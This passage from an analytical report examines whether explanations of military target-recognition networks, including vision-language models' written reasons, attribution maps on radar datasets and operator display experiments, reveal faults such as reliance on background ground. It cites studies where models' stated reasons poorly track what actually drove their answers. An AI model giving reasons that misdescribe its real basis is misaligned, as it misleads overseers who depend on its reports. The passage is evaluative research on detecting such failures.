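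*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test of eight visual language models on more than 5,000 pairs of pictures. An image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, from each picture. The researchers measured how much the model's answer probabilities shifted and checked whether its written reasons mentioned the object. Faithful reasons would mention an object more often when removing it shifted the probabilities a lot.

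They did so only slightly more often. When a model answered first and then explained its answer, the average correlation between the shift and the mention was 0.30 on one set of pictures and 0.26 on the other. When it reasoned in writing before answering, the averages were 0.20 and 0.13. This is surprising, since people might expect reasoning written before an answer to be closer to the answer's cause.

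Editing a picture can itself change a model's answers, so the researchers also had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. For the one model they checked, this shifted the answers much less than removing an object did. Human checkers found mistakes in about 12% of a sample of the edits and their descriptions, which would weaken the correlations somewhat. Even a model with perfectly truthful explanations might not reach a correlation of 1, because a mention is either present or absent, while the shift varies by degree.

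A simpler measure gave the same models high average scores, from 0.90 to 0.95. It counted a failure only if removing an object changed the model's answer and the model's reasons had left out that object. Removing one object rarely changed the answer, so few cases could count as failures. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the higher scores, so a reviewer has to ask what counted as a failure.

Accurate answers do not show that a model's written reasons are true. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination* that models can reach a correct answer through steps that misdescribe the picture, and can also describe the picture correctly and then answer wrongly. A reviewer could test a weapon's written reasons in the same way as its maps, by removing the barrel from pictures of howitzers. If the score hardly changed, the barrel was not an important reason for the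 score, even if the model had named the barrel every time.

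## Explanations of networks trained on radar and infrared targets

Researchers have mostly tested attribution maps on photographs, where anyone can see whether a map marks a dog or the grass behind it. Maps of radar images are harder to check. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, note that an untrained person cannot tell one target from another in radar images. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the radar waves did not reach. It is surrounded by clutter, the speckled echo of the ground. If a map marked four of the bright points, most officers could not say which parts of the vehicle they came from.

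Public data are also scarce. *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) used SAMPLE, which has only about 1,350 radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle. A survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), warns that SAMPLE may have the same problem with backgrounds as MSTAR, the older set that most published work uses.

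### The ground in MSTAR

Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, collected the MSTAR radar images in the 1990s. One of the ten vehicles they show is the 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer of the kind the munition targets. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees.

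The training and test images, including the ground in them, are therefore very similar. The vehicles all stood on flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. If each type of vehicle stood in its own part of the field, a network could identify the type from the grass. Outsiders cannot check whether the vehicles were arranged this way because the details of the collection are not public.

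Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a single-author preprint of November 2026. To measure how well networks could identify vehicles from the surrounding ground, the author blacked out the middle 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128-pixel image in both training and testing. With only a 16-pixel-wide frame left, the networks were 73.3% accurate, compared with 99.1% for whole images and 10% for guessing.

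This shows what a network can learn from the ground, but a network trained on whole images might not use that information. To test this, Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images and then blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the ground in the test images.

| Visible in the test image | All ten vehicles | 2S1 howitzer | BTR-70 troop carrier | ZIL-131 truck | ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun |
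|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 97% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Vehicle and ground | 65% | 97% | 98% | 74% | 72% |
| Shadow and ground | 27% | 5% | 29% | 97% | 4% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 4% | 5% | 34% | 99% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 3% | 6% | 36% | 99% |
| Ground only | 23% | 8% | 70% | 97% | 4% |

The network needed both the howitzer and the grassy ground around it. It recognised 97% of howitzers when the image showed both, but only 3% from the vehicle alone and 8% from the ground alone. A reviewer who knew only its accuracy on whole images would have had no reason to suspect this.

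Other numbers in the table are harder to interpret. The network recognised 97% of the ZIL trucks from images with the truck removed, which might mean that it had learned to recognise the ground. But Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain, which would give it a high score on ZILs whatever the image showed. The ZSU result could have a similar cause if the network gives that label to anything on a black background. Counting how often the network wrongly answers "ZIL" or "ZSU" would settle this. Filling the holes with something that looks like ground, as Belloni and colleagues propose for the shadow, would also make the altered images more like those the network was trained on.

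### What attribution methods added

Belloni and colleagues also made a map for each type of vehicle. They rotated the images so that all the vehicles faced the same way, then used occlusion to find where a small black square caused the most mistakes. For the howitzer and several other vehicles, accuracy fell most when the square covered the area around the turret. For the BTR-70, covering the vehicle lowered accuracy less than covering its surroundings, which fits the table.

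The maps showed a difference between two networks that was not apparent from their accuracy. One network, trained on randomly shifted copies of the images, was 98.5% accurate. The other, trained without them, was 95.1% accurate. The second network's maps suggested that it relied more on the background than on the vehicle for four vehicle types, including the howitzer.

Grad-CAM has given conflicting results on MSTAR. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing applied it to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports that its network used information from the target. Both findings could be right, since the networks were different, but the maps alone cannot show whether the networks relied on different features or one set of maps was wrong. Heiligers and Huizing also found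 that images showing only the vehicle gave 97.2% accuracy. A maker could therefore remove the background with little loss of accuracy, if software could reliably find the vehicle's outline in the field.

Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the vehicle, shadow and clutter regions of each image. With only three regions, they needed just eight versions of each image and could compute the values exactly. In eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. The network that relied most on clutter also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it. The vehicle accounted for only 27% of that network's total.

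They also looked for the cause. One suspect was the signal-to-clutter ratio,

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean brightness of the vehicle / mean brightness of the ground).

If a vehicle is four times as bright as the ground, the ratio of their brightness is about 12 decibels. In MSTAR, this ratio differs between vehicle types but is similar in the training and test images of each type, so it helps to identify them. Li and colleagues brightened or dimmed the ground to give every image a random ratio, such as one between 11 and 14 decibels, and the ground then contributed less to the networks' output. The larger networks still used the ground, probably because its texture had not changed.

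Experiments by Schumacher and colleagues found the basic fault, that recognisers use the ground around a vehicle, years before anyone made gradient maps of deep networks. Later methods added detail about which vehicles it affected, how much and why. Several of these methods are also masking experiments, since Belloni's maps and Li's Shapley values both come from hiding parts of images. For a reviewer who only wants to know whether a recogniser uses the ground, hiding the vehicle works as well as a map and is easier to explain. But somebody has to suspect the ground first, and a map of the whole image may give them reason to.

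Bauer and colleagues argue that an explanation map may be correct even if it does not match what an expert expects, because the network may be using something else in the image. It would therefore be a mistake for an army to choose the explanation method whose maps most neatly highlight the vehicle, since that would select for maps that are reassuring but not necessarily correct.

### Larger datasets and new scenes

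*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduces the largest public set of radar images of vehicles. It covers 40 civilian types in five kinds of scene, but this variety does not fix the problem with backgrounds. In the November preprint, networks whose input excluded the vehicle still reached 63.3% accuracy on the set's standard test, where guessing would give 2.5%.

The author then trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

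| Visible in the image | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| A square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so the background had been misleading the network. But testing in new scenes had exposed a larger drop in accuracy, most of which remains unexplained. The mask left a square 80 pixels wide visible, while the typical vehicle's box was only 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground or shadow. A tighter mask might have helped more, or the vehicles themselves may have looked different in the new scenes.

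The preprint also tests SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network on whole images but was four to six points better at identifying vehicles from the background alone. The author concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. However, the versions in the background test were trained only on backgrounds, so the result shows that SARATR-X can learn more from the background, not that it relies more on it when the vehicle is visible.

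Another fault described in the preprint would probably not show up on a map. The author trained networks on images from two viewing angles, 15 and 60 degrees, but left ten vehicle types out of the 60-degree set. At 60 degrees the networks recognised only 9.0% of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when they were trained without 60-degree images of any vehicle. They mistook 89.5% of the images for one of the other 30 types. The author thinks the networks had learned to classify any image that looks like 60 degrees as a vehicle they had seen at that angle. The viewing angle affects the whole image, so there is no single area for a map to mark. The proposed remedy does not require an explanation of the network. The software should leave the decision to an analyst if the nearest training angle for a possible vehicle is too far from the angle of the image.

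*IRASNet* (2024) describes a network designed to suppress clutter, and uses SHAP to show that clutter contributed less to its decisions than to those of earlier designs. Putting the same vehicles on different ground is a more direct check for reliance on clutter. According to the November preprint, Geng and colleagues did this with MSTAR, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) proposes a network that breaks its internal features into approximate scattering centres, the simple reflectors that radar engineers use to model an echo. An engineer could compare the scattering centres with the shape of a howitzer, though a commander would still need the engineer to interpret them.

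### Boxes in infrared and drone images

The munition's detector draws a box around an object and scores it, so an explanation has to cover both. If a program masks part of the image, the detector may return different boxes, and the program has to work out which one corresponds to the original. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes D-RISE, which runs the detector on randomly masked copies of the image, compares each copy's detections with the original one and keeps the highest similarity. It then adds up the masks, giving more weight to those that preserved the original detection. The resulting map marks the regions the detector needed, but does not show whether hiding a region would have lowered the score or moved the box.

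*A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (Bayer, Münch and Arens, 2021) tests three methods of generating saliency maps on infrared and ordinary images of people, cars and bicycles around a university. It evaluates each map by deleting the pixels the map ranks highest. A lower number means that the detector's score falls faster as pixels are deleted.

| Method | Ordinary images | Long-wave infrared | Time per map |
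|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.1 seconds |
| SIDU | 0.11 | 0.15 | 8.5 seconds |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.17 | 32 seconds |

Only Grad-CAM was fast enough for real-time use, but its maps were the worst at showing which parts of an image the detector needed, especially in infrared. SIDU scored best, but its maps also seemed to highlight random areas, partly because it does not explain any particular label. An operator with ten seconds to abort would therefore have to rely on a poor map or wait for a better one until it was almost too late. Faster computers will shorten the wait, but the tests also need to be repeated on military vehicles.

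*Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a method that saves time by making a full saliency map only for the first frame of a video, then moving and resizing it to follow the object. This works if the detector keeps using the same parts of the object. If a harvester's score jumped from 0.4 to 0.91 between frames, an investigator would want to know what had changed, and a map carried over from an earlier frame could easily fail to show it.

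Research on overhead images has concentrated on ordinary cameras. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023), a review, finds that most work on explaining detectors for these images uses Grad-CAM, SHAP and their variants. One study it covers applied a version of SHAP to a YOLO detector on VisDrone, a set of pictures from drone cameras. These pictures are similar to a munition's daytime camera images, but not to a thermal image of a howitzer 3 km away.

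### The tank detector that learned the weather

People who warn about opaque weapons often tell a story about a US Army network that learned to find camouflaged tanks. It did well on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were and which pictures were sunny. In one, the pictures differed because of how the film was developed. None traces back to an original report. The AI Incident Database still lists the story as Incident 29 and includes this essay among the reports on it.

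The story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He wrote in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks and had suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. According to the essay, the talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall at the company Philco-Ford, whose method apparently removed overall brightness from the pictures before classifying them. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the project had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so he could not publish the results that might have ended the story.

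The example of the wolves in the snow is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The essay quotes the researchers as saying they trained that network badly on purpose, to see whether LIME would help people notice the fault. Their experiment shows that an explanation can reveal a planted fault, but not that one caught a real mistake.

The essay understates the problem when it says that learning the wrong thing from a biased dataset does not seem particularly serious or common in practice, and asks why people repeat a fiction if real examples are plentiful. MSTAR is a real example, with military vehicles and an unintended fault. However, it is a research dataset, and no public evidence shows that a fielded weapon has failed in this way.

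### What carries over to classified recognisers

An army may have far more images than MSTAR contains, from many more places. Its recognisers may also use information that public studies leave out. The November preprint, for instance, used only the brightness of the radar image, not its phase or polarisation. The public percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much any particular weapon relies on the background.

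But the conditions that caused the fault could easily arise in secret too. An army might have only one captured example of a new enemy howitzer and take every picture of it on the same test range. The results on ATRNet-STAR suggest that more images from the same few scenes would not help much.

Researchers close to the armed forces know that a recogniser can rely on the ground. Belloni worked at a centre within Britain's Defence Academy, with a co-author from the arms company Thales, and Li and his co-authors work at China's National University of Defense Technology. After a mistaken strike, a ministry could hardly claim that this problem was unforeseeable.

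The tests carry over to other networks much better than the numbers do. According to the preprint, training one network on backgrounds alone and another on vehicles alone takes two extra training runs. A foreign buyer's reviewer could ask the maker for the results, and should also ask how the finished network responds when engineers hide the howitzer or move it to unfamiliar ground. If the network still gives an empty patch of flattened grass a score of 0.8, the reviewer can reject it without an explanation map.

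## Whether explanations improve an operator's decisions

A reviewer can test the recogniser for weeks by hiding howitzers and moving them to unfamiliar ground. The operator of a munition with a video link has ten seconds to decide, based on an infrared image and the recogniser's score of 0.91. To help, a designer could add an attribution map or a written reason to the screen.

Supporters of such displays predict that the operator will notice when the recogniser has based its score on a wall behind the vehicle, and abort. Sceptics predict that the extra picture will make the recogniser look competent, so the operator will let it attack a harvester that they might have doubted was a target if they had seen only the score. The sceptics worry about overtrust, where people accept a machine's wrong output because they trust it more than they should. Psychologists also call this overreliance or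 automation bias.

### Accepting correct and incorrect advice

An operator can't tell from overall accuracy which predictions are right. Suppose the munition proposes 100 attacks, 80 on howitzers and 20 on harvesters. The operator accepts a proposal by letting the munition dive and rejects it by aborting. The figures are invented.

| Display | Howitzers attacked (of 80) | Harvesters attacked (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
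|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Score with a persuasive explanation | 76 | 14 | 82 |
| Score with an explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation leaves accuracy unchanged, but the munition hits four more harvesters, so experimenters have to report both how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. When people see only the score, they accept correct advice 90% of the time and incorrect advice 50% of the time, a gap of 40 points. The persuasive explanation raises both rates and narrows the gap to 25 points, while the explanation that exposes errors widens it to 70.

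A stricter test records people's judgements before they see the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns drone operators facing possible cyberattacks, logs their decisions before and after they use the interface. It measures how often they rightly switch to the AI's answer and how often they rightly keep their own. If they rightly keep their own answer less often, that suggests they are giving up correct judgements for incorrect advice.

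Asking operators whether they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring how much they rely on it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported fact-checking, measures trust and reliance separately because people may follow bad advice not only out of trust but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

### Experiments on military tasks

The US Army has sponsored much of the research on what it calls agent transparency, showing an operator what a software agent plans to do, why, and how sure it is. The field was still small around 2017, when DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted five studies that had compared different levels of transparency.

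*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) gives supporters the best military evidence of the five. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through a computer, and an agent recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. Performance and trust rose with transparency, and neither workload nor response time increased. Earlier research had found that the benefits came with more work and slower responses.

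However, the agent's plans were wrong because they conflicted with outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, so a participant who understood a plan could catch the mistake by comparing the plan with that information. If a recogniser mistakes a harvester for a howitzer, the error is in how it classified the image, and an operator cannot detect it by knowing the commander's intent.

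Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) also found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that transparency need not increase workload. Adding the agent's uncertainty to the display did not raise trust further, but this is not necessarily a failure, because showing uncertainty should sometimes lower trust.

Larger experiments have studied target identification, but without explaining the advice participants received. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten partly or fully obscured aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds, an adviser described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong. Participants could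 then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But the figures include switches to correct advice, so a higher rate does not by itself mean more overtrust. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practicing, barely better than guessing.

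Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). To isolate overtrust, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features themselves, and at cases where the AI was wrong.

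| | Public sample | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 15.0% to 21.3% | 4.4% to 12.1% |

The cadets were less prone to overtrust, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

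The estimates probably understate how often wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct answer. From the number of trials, the estimates appear to include cases where the AI agreed with a participant's wrong first answer, so there was no correct answer to abandon. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the cadets abandoned about 11% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%.

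The same problem affects the finding that both groups often rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues put such rejections at about 44% of the cadets' trials. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so this figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. It seems more likely that many cadets had already answered correctly and that Kahn and colleagues counted keeping a correct answer as rejecting the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about accepting bad advice than about refusing good advice.

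Operators can also kill civilians by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made little difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible in an army that tests its equipment honestly, but in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. A false claim about testing could therefore mislead a well-trained officer as easily as a false explanation could.

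None of these participants saw an explanation for the AI's identification. Few published experiments seem to have shown soldiers target identifications with explanations and reported how often they accepted correct and incorrect identifications. The case for explanation displays in weapons therefore rests largely on civilian research.

### Evidence from civilian tasks

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on people judging product reviews or answering questions from a law school admission test. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

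According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have tried two main remedies for overtrust. One makes people consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and its reliability.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overtrust compared with simply showing explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An army that chose displays based on operators' preferences might therefore choose one that does less to prevent overtrust.

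Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give the best reason to think explanations can improve decisions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer.

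This account fits the results of Bansal and colleagues. Highlighted words in an exam question may show what the AI used, but the reader still has to solve the question to know whether the AI's answer is right. A path drawn through a maze is easier to check, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Explanations made no significant difference. These averages cover very different tasks, so a good display might still help the operator of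 a particular weapon, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims that it does.

Later results are still mixed. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), domain experts performed better at visual inspections when they were given heatmaps. Visual inspection is closer to a military operator's job than judging book reviews is, since the participants knew what they were looking for and could check the part of the image that the heatmap highlighted.

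*Engaging with AI* (2025) compares several displays. Written explanations hardly changed how much people relied on the AI, and visual ones slightly helped them rely on it at the right times. Showing how certain the AI was produced a significant improvement, but people still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that written explanations supporting an AI's prediction cause overtrust, because people believe plausible text without examining it closely. It tests whether giving these explanations only to people whose trust is low would avoid the problem. In a weapon, this would mean giving a hesitating operator a reason to attack. That might be useful if the target is a howitzer and time is short, but if the system has mistaken a harvester for a howitzer, the explanation could weaken the operator's doubt, which is the last safeguard against the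 attack.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals a prediction and its explanation in stages to separate their effects. It concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that researchers should measure whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as how confident they feel. An army could not assume that a display that works for daytime video would also work for radar.

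### Whether the operator can check the explanation

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people verify the output, and this condition best explains these results. If people can't use an explanation to verify the output, it may raise their confidence without making them more accurate.

In a clear infrared image, an operator could check a map that highlights a long tube. If the tube is a harvester's unloading pipe, the map has drawn attention to the mistake. This may save a second or two of searching, which could matter when the operator has only ten seconds. But a box around the vehicle would also draw attention to it, so any test of the map should include a group of operators who see only the box.

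Saliency maps are least useful when the image is hard to interpret, which is when the operator most wants help. In a radar image, or a thermal image of a vehicle 3 km away, the operator may be unable to tell what the map has highlighted. People also tend to rely more on target markers when the targets are far away and hard to see, even though they are then least able to correct the markers' mistakes.

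Operators need more than an attribution map, even one they can check. *CX-ToM* (2021), a study of image recognition, compares such maps with an interactive system that adapts its explanations to the user. The interactive system did better at increasing people's trust when the network was right and their distrust when it was wrong. This may be partly because, as Rudin objects, maps do not show how a network uses the parts of an image they mark. But using an interactive system takes time, so it would suit a reviewer or a crew in training better than an operator during an attack.

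Two explanations might be more useful to an operator when they conflict. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) notes that people are more likely to question an AI's decision if its visual and written explanations disagree. If the written explanation mentioned a barrel but the visual one highlighted the ground, the operator would have a reason to abort without understanding the network. The operator would get no such warning if both explanations were wrong in the same way.

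Explaining a system's mistakes can also lead people to rely on it too much. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes an experiment in which people relied more on a decision aid after learning why it made errors. That is appropriate if they learn to recognise the errors, but a good explanation alone is no reason to trust the aid more in every situation.

### Expertise, time and workload

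Expertise helps because a person who can identify the target independently can compare their own answer with the AI's. *AI Knows Best?* cites evidence that non-experts are more prone to overtrust because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. For the munition, the relevant expertise is mostly knowing what howitzers and harvesters look like in infrared. A course on neural networks would be less useful, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short one might even make people rely on the AI more.

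Time pressure can cancel these advantages. Suppose each munition proposes an attack every five minutes on average. An operator supervising 30 of them gets a proposal every ten seconds. If it takes six seconds to inspect the image and another six to read the explanation, the operator can properly check only 25 of the 30 proposals that arrive in five minutes. With the image alone, the operator would have time to check all 30.

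If the munition dives unless somebody aborts, the other five attacks go ahead unchecked. If it needs approval, they do not happen, and the army loses some real targets. This design choice probably matters more for protecting civilians than which attribution method the screen uses.

Armies have a strong incentive to give each person more to check. Kahn and colleagues report that the US 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which identifies targets with computer vision, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people, where the older cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Maven helps people select targets and is not itself an autonomous weapon, but the same incentive to use fewer people applies wherever people have to check a machine's proposals.

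Puscas expects some explanation tools to add to the workload in intense combat, when an operator has little time to review them. She warns that dashboards can overwhelm people with detail, reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, and persuade them when they should check further. Users may also interpret the same display differently.

She distinguishes explanations of past outputs from real-time displays of what a system is doing, and thinks the displays are arguably more valuable during operations. For the munition, a display could show which object it is tracking, how the score has changed and how long the operator has left to abort. It could show all of this without explaining why the network produced the score.

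Puscas also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved performance, including when people had to take over from it. These findings agree with *Engaging with AI* and are compatible with her doubts about displaying a bare percentage, if the number is accurate. Since the recogniser's score is not a probability, a statement such as "in tests over farmland, 4 in 10 objects with this score were not howitzers" would be more useful than the score, and engineers could produce it without explaining the network.

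A display also cannot keep people alert indefinitely. Puscas notes that sustained attention is difficult even for selected and trained personnel, and that errors increase the longer people spend on repetitive supervision. Designers can make operators record their own identification before the score appears, as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but an operator supervising 30 munitions would rarely have time.

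### From the laboratory to combat

Most participants in these studies were civilians who risked a small payment at most. The West Point cadets got bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade for taking part. It is hard to know how higher stakes would change the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people checked more carefully when more money depended on it, and an officer who might kill a farmer has a much stronger reason to check. But an officer under fire may also die by waiting, and the Vincennes crew shot down an airliner despite having strong reasons to be careful.

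The experiments probably underestimate overtrust in one respect, because their AI was often wrong. Mercado and colleagues' agent failed in three missions out of eight, and the advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time. An army would not field a recogniser that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more overtrust errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After 200 correct identifications, an operator may barely look at the next image. Better recognisers will propose fewer wrong attacks, but operators may catch a smaller share of them.

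The aircraft experiments also measured only one kind of overtrust, following incorrect advice. They could not show whether people overlook something because the machine has raised no alert. An operator might miss an ambulance beside a howitzer because the recogniser detects only howitzers, and an explanation of the howitzer's score would not alert the operator to the ambulance.

An army that wants an explanation display should test it with its own operators, at realistic speed and workload, and with errors as rare as it expects in use. It should compare the display with the score alone and with a plain box around the target, and publish how often operators accepted correct and incorrect proposals. The trial must be large because errors are rare. If 1% of proposals are wrong, 100 operators would each have to judge 100 images to produce 100 chances to catch a mistake.

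Puscas also warns that even with a display that fully explained the weapon's output, people might place all the blame for a wrong strike on the operator who saw the explanation, although the machine had made the identification. That might benefit a manufacturer or a ministry by shifting blame away from it. An operator with ten seconds and a map that only an engineer can interpret has not had a fair chance to prevent the strike.

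All of this assumes that somebody is watching. Nobody is watching in the original example, so even a perfect explanation could not stop the dive. The crew could still study explanations of test images before launch. Puscas thinks explanations can improve people's understanding of a system when there is time to review them, and the crew has that time during training.

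## Statistical testing as a substitute for explanation

A crew in training will probably see test results as well as explanations, and many engineers would say the results matter more. They argue that if the recogniser has attacked almost no civilian vehicles in thousands of trials, an army may use it even if nobody knows why it works.

Medicine offers the best comparison for this argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and after half a century of use they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because of a theory about how cancer returns, which clinical trials later showed was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses developed cancer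 and died at higher rates.

Defenders of opaque medical software argue that where people understand causes poorly, careful trials deserve more trust than explanations. They add that insisting on a simpler but less accurate model can lead to deaths. Critics answer that doctors may help patients more with a less accurate system that they can interpret.

The defenders would allow a system only for tasks in which trials have shown it to be accurate, test it on data from varied settings, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why these conditions matter. It gave asthma patients a lower risk than other people, which was correct, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The defenders correctly say that nobody had tested the network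 for that decision. But more tests on the same hospital records would not have revealed the danger, and somebody had to look at how the network treated asthma to find it.

Weapons also differ from drugs in ways that weaken the comparison. A drug stays the same after its trial, while an army may retrain a recogniser every few months. Doctors can follow their patients afterwards, but an army may never learn what its munition hit. Still, the medical cases show that people sometimes have good grounds to rely on something they cannot explain. Whether an army has such grounds depends on what its tests can prove.

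### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers show the recogniser 300 civilian trucks and none scores 0.8 or more. The false engagement rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of all 300 scoring below 0.8 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

The 95% means that a recogniser with a true rate of 1% or more would pass such a test no more than about one time in twenty. It does not mean that this recogniser has a 95% chance of being good enough.

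Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on driverless cars, give the general formula for the number of clean trials n:

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R),

where C is the confidence and R is the chance that a single trial goes without a failure. For C = 0.95 and R = 0.99, n is 299. For a false engagement rate below 1 in 10,000, R is 0.9999 and n is about 30,000. A quick approximation at 95% confidence is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.

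A single failure makes the task considerably harder.

| False engagements in the test | Upper bound on the rate after 300 trucks | Trucks needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 63,000 |

A recogniser that only just meets the requirement will usually fail the test. Even one with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trucks without a mistake. The maker will then be tempted to call the mistake a fluke, correct it and start counting again from the next truck. For the test to be honest, the testers have to state in advance how many trucks they will use and how many failures they will accept.

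### What the rate means in the search area

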